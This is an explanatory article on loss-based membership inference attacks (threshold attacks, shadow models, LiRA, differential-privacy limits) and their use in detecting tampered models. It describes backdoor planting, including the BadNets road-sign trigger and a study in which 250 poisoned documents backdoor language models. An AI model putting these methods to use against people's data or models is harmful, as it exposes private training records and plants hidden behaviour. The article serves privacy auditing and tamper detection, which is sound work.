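# Loss-based membership inference and its use for detecting backdoored models

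## Background: loss, training data and backdoors

In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a machine-learning model's behaviour to guess whether the model trained on a particular example. In the simplest attacks, the attacker uses only the model's loss on the example and guesses "yes" when it is low. A tester can also use losses to judge whether someone has tampered with a model, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour in it. The tester measures the model's losses on a chosen set of inputs and compares them with the losses of untampered models.

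### Loss

Loss is a number that says how badly a model predicts an example. For classifiers and language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct answer})$$

If a road-sign classifier assigns "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a stop sign, its loss on that photograph is 0.105. If the probability is only 0.1, the loss is 2.303. The loss is zero when the correct answer has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

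A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.303. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens. Papers on language models often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average loss of 1.204 and a perplexity of 3.33.

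### Members, non-members and the generalisation gap

An example in a model's training data is a member, and any other example is a non-member. Training adjusts the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its predictions, so as to reduce the loss on the members. Some of what the model picks up this way is general. Stop signs are red and octagonal, and a model that has learned this does better on new photographs too. Some of it is peculiar to the training photographs (a smudge on one lens, a wrong label) and lowers the loss on those photographs alone. Members therefore tend to end up with lower losses than new examples from the same source, and the difference between the averages is the generalisation gap:

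$$\text{generalisation gap} = \text{average loss on new data} - \text{average loss on training data}$$

If a model has an average loss of 0.2 on its training data and 0.7 on new data, the gap is 0.5. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) average this gap over all possible training sets drawn from the same distribution, and say that a model overfits when the gap is large. Because the gap compares averages, it doesn't show whether a particular example was in the training data. A blurred photograph can still have a high loss after the model has trained on it, and an easy one can have a low loss even if the model has never seen it.

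### What membership inference is for, and where it came from

Attackers can use membership inference to learn private information about people. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient may well have the disease. Developers can also run membership inference on their own models as a privacy audit. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) have such audits in mind for language models trained further on a smaller and possibly sensitive dataset. Membership can also serve as evidence that a model was trained on particular data. In *From Training Exposure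 to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point to copyright disputes and to benchmark contamination, where a model has trained on the questions later used to test it.

Membership inference was applied to DNA before it was applied to machine learning. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether one person's DNA was present in a pooled sample from many people. At each of hundreds of thousands of positions where human genomes commonly vary, they compared the person's genotype with the frequency of a variant in the pool and in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose that both of the person's copies carry the variant, a frequency of 1, while the frequency is 0.50 in the reference population and 0.51 in the pool. The person is then closer to the pool by 0.01. One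 such difference means nothing by itself, but a consistent tendency in the same direction over half a million positions is strong evidence that the person's DNA is in the pool. The method identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture, which suggested that someone could use the summary statistics from a genetic study to tell whether a person took part. The method depended on a reference population that matched the pool, and membership tests on models similarly depend on a fair comparison.

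Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) credit Shokri and colleagues with the first membership inference attacks on machine-learning models in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. The method of Shokri and colleagues uses shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the target, using data similar to the target's training data. Because the tester chose the shadow models' training data, they know which examples are members and can see how a model's outputs on members differ from its outputs on non-members. Shokri and colleagues collected outputs from many shadow models, labelled each one "in" or "out", and trained a second classifier, the attack model, to tell them apart. They then used the attack model to classify the target's outputs.

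Their targets included classifiers that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping records to sort customers by purchase style. With two styles, Google's model was right on 99.9% of its training records and 98.4% of new ones. The attack's precision, the share of flagged records that really were members, was 0.505, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing. With 100 styles, accuracy stayed at 99.9% on training records but fell to 65.9% on new ones, and the attack's precision rose to 0.935. The size of this gap is not the only factor, since one of the Amazon models had a wider gap (100% against 50.4%) but leaked less than Google's, with a median precision across purchase styles of 0.84 against 0.94. Yeom and colleagues later replaced shadow models with a fixed threshold on the loss.

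### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a kind of content. Tampering is broader and covers any unauthorised change to a model's training data, training or weights. A clean model is one that its maker trained as declared, without tampering. Some papers use "trojan" instead of "backdoor", and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the two words as near-equivalents.

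In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who pays a malicious outside firm to train a detector for American road signs. The firm copies some of the training photographs, adds a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copied stop sign, changes the label to "speed limit", and trains on the originals and the copies together. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The probability it assigned to "stop" was therefore at most 0.05, which gives a loss of at least 3.0 on the correct label.

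The customer would usually check the network's accuracy on photographs held back from training. This misses the backdoor because none of those photographs has a yellow square on it, and the customer has no reason to add one. On ordinary photographs, the backdoored network scored 89.3%, and a network trained without a backdoor scored 90.0%. A version with a picture of a flower as its trigger scored 90.2%. However, the averages hid some damage. A version with a picture of a bomb as its trigger scored 76.3% on ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the clean network. Someone with both networks might have noticed the difference, but the customer has only one and cannot tell whether tampering lowered its accuracy or the detector is simply weak on speed-limit signs.

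A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a fixed number of poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. When a prompt ended with the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the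 pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours than producing gibberish.

Attackers can also hide malicious code in the files that come with a model. In a February 2026 post, Microsoft treats this as a familiar malware problem that existing scanning tools can address. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it is learned behavior rather than code.

### Two questions

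Membership inference and the detection of tampered models both use losses, but they hold different things fixed. The probe set is the set of inputs on which a tester measures a suspect model, and the reference pool is the set of models of known status used for comparison.

| | Was this example in the training data? | Is this model clean? |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester classifies | One example, for a given model | One model, on given inputs |
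| What counts as a positive | A member | A tampered model |
| What the tester measures | The model's loss on the example | The model's losses on the probe set |
| What gives the number its meaning | Losses on known members and non-members | Losses of the models in the reference pool |

In the left-hand column, a low loss is suspicious. In the right-hand column, whether a high or low loss is suspicious depends on the input and on the answer the tester scores it against. For example, the stop sign with the Post-it note has a high loss when scored against "stop" and a loss of about 0.05 when scored against "speed limit".

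### Error rates, ROC curves and AUC

Either kind of test makes two kinds of mistake, and two rates keep track of them. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags wrongly. Suppose that a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and flags every example whose loss falls below a threshold. The counts in this table are invented:

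| Flag if loss is below | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 700 | 450 | 70% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 950 | 850 | 95% | 85% |

Raising the threshold correctly classifies more members but also misclassifies more non-members as members. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Connecting the four points above and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.66.

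Two tests with the same AUC can differ considerably at low false positive rates, where an accusation of membership is most credible. Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate at one very low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the method of Ilić and colleagues caught 14.0% of members, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. Performance at low false positive rates matters even more when members are rare among the candidates, which Jayaraman and colleagues consider the normal situation. In their example, the members are patients admitted to hospitals during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city.

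### What the tester can see

NIST sorts attackers by what they know, from black-box (they can query the system and know little else) to white-box (they know everything about it), with a range of gray-box cases in between. For loss tests it helps to be more specific about what a tester may have:

- Outputs only, meaning a label or some generated text. The tester cannot read off the loss, but the outputs still leak. When Shokri and colleagues cut a purchase classifier's output from a full list of probabilities to the single most likely label, the accuracy of their attack fell from 0.92 to 0.66, still well above the 0.5 of guessing. For language models, *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) takes the route in its title and estimates the missing probabilities.
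- Probabilities. If they include the probability of the correct answer, or of every token in a given text, the tester can calculate the loss exactly.
- Weights. The tester can run the model without limit and examine its internal workings. Some backdoor scanners, Microsoft's among them, need the model's files and cannot work through a query interface.
- Training data. The tester knows which examples are members and can search them for poisoned ones. A person who downloads a model often has its weights without this.
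- A clean original, either the same model from before the suspected tampering or a twin that differs only in the matter under test. Banaei and colleagues made such a pair on purpose. They re-ran one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, from the same random seed as the official run, and changed only selected chunks of the data.

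## Running the loss-threshold attack on single examples

Shokri and colleagues' attack is a trained classifier, so it gives little insight into why some models leak more than others. Yeom and colleagues devised two attacks that need only one query to the model and are simple enough to analyse by hand. For both, they derived a formula that links the attacker's success to how much the model overfits.

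### The membership experiment

Yeom and colleagues score attacks with a game between a model's owner and an attacker:

1. The owner draws a training set of n examples at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The owner flips a fair coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the owner picks a random example from the training set. If it lands tails, the owner draws a fresh example from the population.
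4. The attacker receives the example with its correct label and may query the model. The attacker also knows n and the distribution of the population, and guesses how the coin landed.

The membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one. Since the coin is fair, half of the examples are members and half are not, and the advantage equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

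$$\text{advantage} = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{FPR})\right) - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. In the previous section's invented table, it is 0.04 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5, 0.25 at 1.0 and 0.10 at 2.0, so 1.0 is the best threshold by this measure.

In step 3, the owner draws the fresh example from the whole population, including the training set, so the example alone carries no information about the coin flip and any advantage has to come from the model. If the owner excluded the training examples, an attacker could beat chance without the model by answering "member" for examples that random sampling was likely to pick. Occasionally a fresh draw is a training example, and an attacker who answers "member" is then marked wrong, but this almost never matters in a large population.

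The game also assumes that examples are independent draws from one population. Real training data often comes from one hospital or one region, while the non-members come from elsewhere. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, found that standard attacks did significantly better in situations like these than in the independent case. Part of an attack's success in these cases may reflect where the records came from. A tester who wants to know what a model has retained about individual examples therefore needs members and non-members from the same source.

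### The bounded-loss attack

Suppose the loss is at most B. The attacker computes the model's loss on the example and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise "member". The answer is always "member" when the loss is zero, always "non-member" when it is B, and equally likely to be either when it is B/2.

The advantage follows in a few lines. The true positive rate is one minus the probability of answering "non-member" to a member, and the false positive rate is one minus the probability of answering "non-member" to a non-member. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

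$$\text{advantage} = \Pr(\text{answer "non-member"} \mid \text{non-member}) - \Pr(\text{answer "non-member"} \mid \text{member})$$

$$= \frac{\text{average loss on new data}}{B} - \frac{\text{average loss on training data}}{B} = \frac{\text{generalisation gap}}{B}$$

The proof holds for any kind of model and any distribution of bounded losses, so any model with a positive generalization gap in such a loss leaks some membership information.

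The simplest bounded loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 when a classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. B is then 1, and the attacker answers "member" exactly when the model classifies the example correctly. The attacker's advantage is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on new data. This attacker would have an advantage of 0.34 against Google's purchase classifier with 100 styles. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 60% of the flagged records would be members. The shadow-model attack did far better on that model, so the outputs contain much more information about membership than whether the answer is correct.

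The negative log loss has no upper bound, so the attack does not apply to it directly. An attacker could impose a bound by treating every probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes B equal to 9.21. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.2 on training data and 0.7 on new data, and the cap hardly changes these averages. The gap of 0.5 then gives the attacker an advantage of only about 0.05. The attack is weak here because nearly all the losses are far below B. Even at a loss of 0.7, the attacker answers "non-member" only 8% of the time. The result is more useful for guaranteeing that leakage exists than for finding members.

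### The threshold attack

An attacker who knows how errors are distributed can do better. Yeom and colleagues describe this attack for regression, where a model predicts a number, the error is the true value minus the prediction, and the loss is the error squared. The attacker guesses that an example was in the training data if an error of that size is more likely on training data than on new data, and otherwise guesses that it was not.

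Linear regression conventionally assumes that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. Let the errors have a mean of zero in both cases, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_S$ on the training set and $\sigma_D$ on the population. Researchers often publish these figures with a model, so an attacker may well have them. If the model overfits, $\sigma_D$ is larger than $\sigma_S$. The training curve is then tall and narrow, the population curve is low and wide, and the two cross at some error $t$ on either side of zero. At the crossing point the two densities are equal:

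$$\frac{1}{\sigma_S}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma_S^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma_D^2}$$

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in $t$ gives:

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_D}{\sigma_S} = \frac{t^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_S^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_D^2}\right)$$

Writing $r$ for the ratio $\sigma_D/\sigma_S$ and solving for $t$:

$$t = \sigma_D\sqrt{\frac{2\ln r}{r^2-1}}$$

The attacker answers "member" when the error is between $-t$ and $t$. The true positive rate is the share of training errors in that range, and the false positive rate is the share of population errors in it. The error function, erf, supplies both numbers, because $\text{erf}(x/\sqrt{2})$ is the probability that a Gaussian quantity falls within $x$ standard deviations of its mean. The advantage is therefore:

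$$\text{advantage} = \text{erf}\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right) - \text{erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)$$

If a model's errors are spread twice as widely on the population as on its training data, then $r = 2$ and the square root in the formula for $t$ is 0.68. This puts the threshold at 0.68 population standard deviations, or 1.36 training standard deviations. About 83% of members and about 50% of non-members have errors below the threshold. The advantage is about 0.32, and the attacker guesses correctly 66% of the time.

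The false positive rate is high because the narrow curve sits inside the wide one. A model's predictions for new examples are often close to the truth, so those examples look like members if judged only by the size of the error. If half of the candidates are members, 62% of the flagged examples are members. If there are ten non-members for every member, that share drops to 14%, although the advantage is still 0.32. This is why Jayaraman and colleagues object to relying on advantage alone.

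The table gives the formula's values for several ratios. The last column is for an attacker who knows only $\sigma_S$ and uses it as the threshold.

| $\sigma_D/\sigma_S$ | Threshold, in units of $\sigma_S$ | True positive rate | False positive rate | Advantage | Advantage with threshold at $\sigma_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
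| 3 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.83 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

### Setting the threshold with less information

Often only one standard error is published for a model. In that case, Yeom and colleagues suggest assuming that the model does not overfit badly. As $r$ approaches 1, the crossing point approaches $\sigma_S$, so the attacker answers "member" whenever the error is smaller than $\sigma_S$. With Gaussian errors, this rule identifies 68% of members however much the model overfits, so its advantage cannot exceed 0.68. At moderate values of $r$, its advantage is only slightly smaller than with the exact crossing point.

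The square of $\sigma_S$ is the average squared error on the training data, so comparing an error with $\sigma_S$ is the same as comparing the example's loss with the average training loss. This version of the rule works for any loss, including a classifier's, and the only number the attacker needs is the average training loss, which developers often report.

An attacker who knows the training method and can sample from the population can also train models of the same kind and measure their errors on members and non-members. In Jayaraman and colleagues' procedure, the attacker trains one shadow model, used only to set the threshold, on a sample as large as the target's training set. The attacker computes this model's losses on the examples it was trained on and on fresh examples, then chooses the threshold that catches the most members while keeping the false positive rate under a chosen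 limit, and uses that threshold on the target.

### Tests on regression and tree models

Yeom and colleagues tested the formula on ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) and on decision trees, using three datasets:

- Eyedata has 200 gene-expression measurements from each of 120 samples of rat eye tissue.
- IWPC, named after the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, has the demographic, medical and genetic details of 4,819 patients. The models predicted the square root of each patient's weekly dose of warfarin.
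- The Netflix data covers 2,416 users who rated one film, *Dragon Ball Z: Trunks Saga*. The models predicted that rating from which of 17,769 other films each user had rated.

They estimated $\sigma_S$ from the errors on the data a model was fitted to. For $\sigma_D$ they used leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model without one example and measures the error on that example. They then split the data at random, trained on 75% of it, attacked the model, and averaged the results over 100 splits. They varied the regularisation and structure of the models, which gave a range of ratios between the two standard deviations.

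When the attacker knew both standard deviations, the measured advantage agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only $\sigma_S$, the attack did much better than the formula predicted, and sometimes better than the attack that used both numbers. The training errors were not quite Gaussian. They had roughly the right shape but a much higher peak at zero, so the $\sigma_S$-only attack, whose threshold was closer to zero, missed few members and excluded more non-members. One overfitted decision tree got so many training examples exactly right that the bar at zero would have been almost ten times the height of the graph. The attack that used both numbers set its threshold where the two assumed Gaussian curves cross, which is the best threshold only if the errors follow those curves.

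### Tests on neural networks

Yeom and colleagues also attacked convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers at the time, using the average training loss as the threshold. They used 17,500 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 15,000 each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and split each set equally between training and testing. They varied the overfitting by repeatedly doubling the network's width, from 1 filter in the first layers to 128. The Gaussian formula is not guaranteed to hold for these losses, which are never negative and have no upper limit. The measured advantages fit the formula less closely than they did for the regression models, but they still rose with the generalisation gap.

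On networks of the size that Shokri and colleagues had used, both attacks caught more than 99% of members. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision, assuming that the attacks caught every member.

| | Precision, average-loss threshold | Implied false positive rate | Precision, shadow models | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 98% | 0.517 | 93% |
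| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 44% | 0.72–0.74 | 35–39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 14% | above 0.99 | 1% or less |

On CIFAR-100, the simple threshold wrongly flags about one non-member in seven, while the shadow-model attack flags at most about one in a hundred. Yeom and colleagues describe their attack's precision as only slightly lower than the shadow-model attack's, which is fair for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, where neither attack is much better than guessing, but not for CIFAR-100.

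The threshold attack needs only one query and one published number, while the shadow-model attacker must first train many models. The paper gives the number of shadow models as hundreds, but an extended journal version, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, corrects this to dozens.

Jayaraman and colleagues later ran both attacks on the same networks, using five shadow models for Shokri and colleagues' attack. Each network had two hidden layers and was trained on 10,000 records. Purchase-100X is an enlarged version of the shopping data, Texas-100 holds hospital records, and RCV1X holds Reuters news articles. The accuracy gap in the table is also the advantage of an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly.

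| | Accuracy gap | Advantage, average-loss threshold | Advantage, tuned threshold | Advantage, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100X | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Texas-100 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| RCV1X | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

By this measure, the tuned threshold matches or beats the shadow-model attack on all three datasets. When the attacker instead aimed for the highest possible precision, the shadow-model attack did clearly better on Texas-100 (89% against 76%) and RCV1X (92% against 58%).

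The choice of threshold mattered most on Purchase-100X. Raising it from the average training loss, 0.0001, to the best value, 0.0006, increased the true positive rate from about 64% to 99% and the false positive rate only from about 30% to 37%. The average-loss rule had caught over 99% of members in the networks of Yeom and colleagues, so how well it works depends on the shape of the loss distribution, which cannot be inferred from the average. Tuning the threshold brought no improvement on RCV1X.

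On Purchase-100X, about 959 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero, so even the strictest threshold that flags any examples has a false positive rate of about 10%. An attacker who can tolerate only 1% therefore cannot use this attack.

A threshold tuned on the attacker's own models also fits the target imperfectly. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran each attack twice, once with thresholds set from the target's true membership labels and once with thresholds set from five shadow models. For an attack that uses a separate threshold on the model's confidence for each class, switching to shadow models lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 81.9% to 80.3%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 56.0%, which cut the advantage by more than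 half, from 0.26 to 0.12. Papers that use the true membership labels to choose the best threshold therefore report better results than an outside attacker could achieve.

### How closely leakage follows the gap

Recent experiments confirm that leakage rises and falls with overfitting. Chen and colleagues tracked several attacks through the training of an image classifier, and nearly all of them became more accurate as training went on and the gap widened. Deliberately mislabelling 10% of the training images raised the accuracy of the confidence attack from 81.9% to 87.4%, since a network can only fit a wrong label by memorising it. Pretraining on other images had the opposite effect. The same attack was right 82.2% of the time on a network trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch, but only 58.2% of the time on a pretrained network fine-tuned on those images. Chen and colleagues attribute this to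 the smaller steps that fine-tuning takes.

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on Purchase100, the original shopping data with 100 styles, using several methods meant to reduce leakage. It then attacked each network with tests based on the loss and on the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are). The figures below are in percentage points, and the advantage is the highest over all thresholds.

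| Training method | Accuracy on new data | Accuracy gap | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| Early stopping | 89.6 | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| Weak penalty on large weights | 89.3 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Medium penalty | 88.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Strong penalty | 76.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5 | 10.6 | 16.4 |

The advantage is slightly higher than the accuracy gap in every row. This is expected because an attacker can always match the gap by answering "member" when the model is right, and the full probabilities provide additional information. The first three changes to training also improved accuracy on new data, so reducing leakage does not always make a model worse.

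Label smoothing is an exception. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower one and divides the rest among the other classes. With label smoothing, the accuracy gap barely changed, but the advantage rose by 2.5 points. Khalil and colleagues suggest that the method may leave a recognisable pattern in the predictions on training examples.

### A limit from differential privacy

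The results so far show that attacks work at least to some degree, while differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, whether or not it uses the loss. A training method is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Yeom and colleagues proved that the membership advantage is then at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$.

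Including an example in the training data can change the probability that an attacker answers "member" by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. The true positive rate is thus at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false positive rate, and the difference between them is at most $(e^\varepsilon - 1)$ times the false positive rate. Since the false positive rate cannot exceed 1, the difference is at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$.

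At ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.11, but at ε = 1 it is 1.72, which rules out nothing because no advantage can exceed 1. The bound has force only when ε is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Later work tightened it. *That which we call private* (2019) uses the same inequality but solves it for the false positive rate, which gives a limit of $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. Humphries and colleagues add that the factor of $e^\varepsilon$ must also apply to the answer "non-member". Combining the two conditions gives:

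$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^\varepsilon - 1}{e^\varepsilon + 1}$$

At ε = 1, these limits are 0.63 and 0.46. (Many practical methods also allow a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, which raises the limits slightly.)

Measured attacks usually fall far short of these limits. Khalil and colleagues trained a version of their shopping classifier with ε = 2.38, for which the tightest of the three formulas allows an advantage of about 0.83, but the measured advantage was 0.007. This training also reduced accuracy on new records from 87.5% to 61.2%. Jayaraman and colleagues found that even ε = 100, far too large to guarantee anything, reduced the best advantage of the loss threshold on Purchase-100X from 0.62 to about 0.2. A low score against known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, since a better attack may exist, but it suggests that the noise added in training disrupts the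 loss signal even when ε is too large to give a useful guarantee.

The proofs rely on the membership experiment's assumption that examples are independent. Differential privacy limits the influence of one example, but if the training set contains many related examples, an attacker can learn about one from the others. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split a dataset into members and non-members so that the members resembled one another. They found that attacks could then identify members perfectly, even after differentially private training.

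### A gap is sufficient for leakage but not necessary

The bounded-loss attack shows that a gap is enough for leakage, but a model can also leak membership without one. Suppose every member has a loss of exactly 0.5, while half of the non-members have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero, yet anyone who knows the pattern can identify every member. An attacker can use any difference between the two loss distributions.

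Real models can also leak more membership information than the ordinary generalisation gap would reveal. Yeom and colleagues built a malicious training algorithm that hides membership information in a model that generalises almost as well as an honestly trained one. Well-meant training can also cause this extra leakage. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* examines classifiers trained to keep their answers steady when someone slightly alters the input. Their answers tend to be steadier on training examples than on new ones, so the attacker estimates how much an input must change before the model's answer does. On a set of 1,560 photographs of 12 people's faces, the attack's advantage was around 0.8 in many settings, which means that it was right about 90% of the time.

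A few examples can also be badly exposed even when the gap is small. Khalil and colleagues looked at which members an attacker could still identify at a low false positive rate in models that did not overfit. Many were outliers within their class, such as noisy or unusual images that lay far from the typical image of that class in the network's internal representation. Such an example may have a fairly high loss even after training, so a single threshold for the whole dataset would miss it. To catch it, an attacker needs a separate threshold for each example, based on what counts as a low loss for that example.

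## Correcting for hard examples and reporting errors properly

A single loss threshold produces errors because some examples are easier than others. The four photographs in this table are invented, and the last column gives the usual loss on each photograph for similar models trained without it.

| Photograph | In the training data? | Target's loss | Usual loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Yes | 0.01 | 0.05 |
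| Clean yield sign | No | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Stop sign half covered in snow | Yes | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Faded sign at dusk | No | 2.40 | 2.40 |

To catch the snowy stop sign, an attacker has to set the threshold above 0.60, which wrongly counts the clean yield sign as a member too. Comparing the last two columns avoids this error, because the target's loss is a quarter of the usual value or less for both members and equal to the usual value for both non-members.

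Real images vary in the same way. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared an image's loss in models trained on it with its loss in the other models. Some images had a low loss even in models that had never seen them. Among the rest, training brought the loss close to zero for some images and left it fairly high for others. An attacker therefore needs to know both an example's loss in models not trained on it and how much training on it lowers that loss.

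### The likelihood ratio attack

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates both for each example. Carlini and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Draw many training sets from data like the target's. Put the example in half of them and leave it out of the other half. Train a shadow model on each set, which gives "IN" models and "OUT" models.
2. Ask every shadow model for the probability p of the example's correct label, and convert it to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
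3. Fit one Gaussian to the logits of the IN models and another to the logits of the OUT models.
4. Query the target model and compute its logit on the example.
5. Divide the height of the IN curve at that logit by the height of the OUT curve. The result is the likelihood ratio.
6. Answer "member" if the ratio is above a threshold, chosen to give the desired false positive rate on known non-members.

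The logit is the loss on a different scale, since p is e raised to the power of minus the loss. Logits are useful because they are roughly Gaussian, while losses and probabilities are not. Probabilities, for example, cluster near 0 and 1. The attacker therefore needs only a mean and a standard deviation to describe each distribution of logits, and can estimate how rare an extreme value is without having seen one.

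LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more true positives than one that thresholds this ratio. Flagging a logit adds true positives in proportion to how often IN models produce it, and false positives in proportion to how often OUT models do. An attacker who can tolerate only a few false positives therefore catches the most members by flagging the logits with the highest ratio of IN to OUT frequency first and working down the list until the false positive limit is reached. The guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the true distributions. LiRA only estimates them, and it reduces the whole model to one number, so it is only approximately the best test.

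The following table applies the attack to two of the invented photographs, with invented Gaussians.

| | Snowy stop sign (member) | Clean yield sign (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Logit | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| IN models: mean, standard deviation | 0.3, 0.8 | 4.6, 0.8 |
| OUT models: mean, standard deviation | −2.4, 1.0 | 3.5, 0.8 |
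| Likelihood ratio | 36 | 0.39 |

The snowy sign has 20 times the loss of the yield sign, but the target's logit on the snowy sign is 36 times as likely if that sign was in the training data as if it was not. The target's logit on the yield sign is more likely if that sign was not in the training data.

### The offline version

The attack above is the online version. Its drawback is that the attacker must train new models whenever a new example comes up, because half of them have to include it. The offline version uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train in advance. It asks how often a model that never saw the example would be at least as confident as the target:

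$$\text{tail probability} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\text{logit} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a given value, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the OUT logits. A small tail probability points to membership. (Some papers report one minus this number, so that a high score means "member".)

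For the snowy sign, the target's logit is (0.2 + 2.4)/1.0 = 2.6 standard deviations above the OUT mean, which gives a tail probability of 0.5%. For the yield sign, it is at the mean, which gives 50%. An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% flags the snowy sign, but one who accepts only 0.1% does not. Without IN models, the attacker cannot check whether 0.2 is a typical logit for a member.

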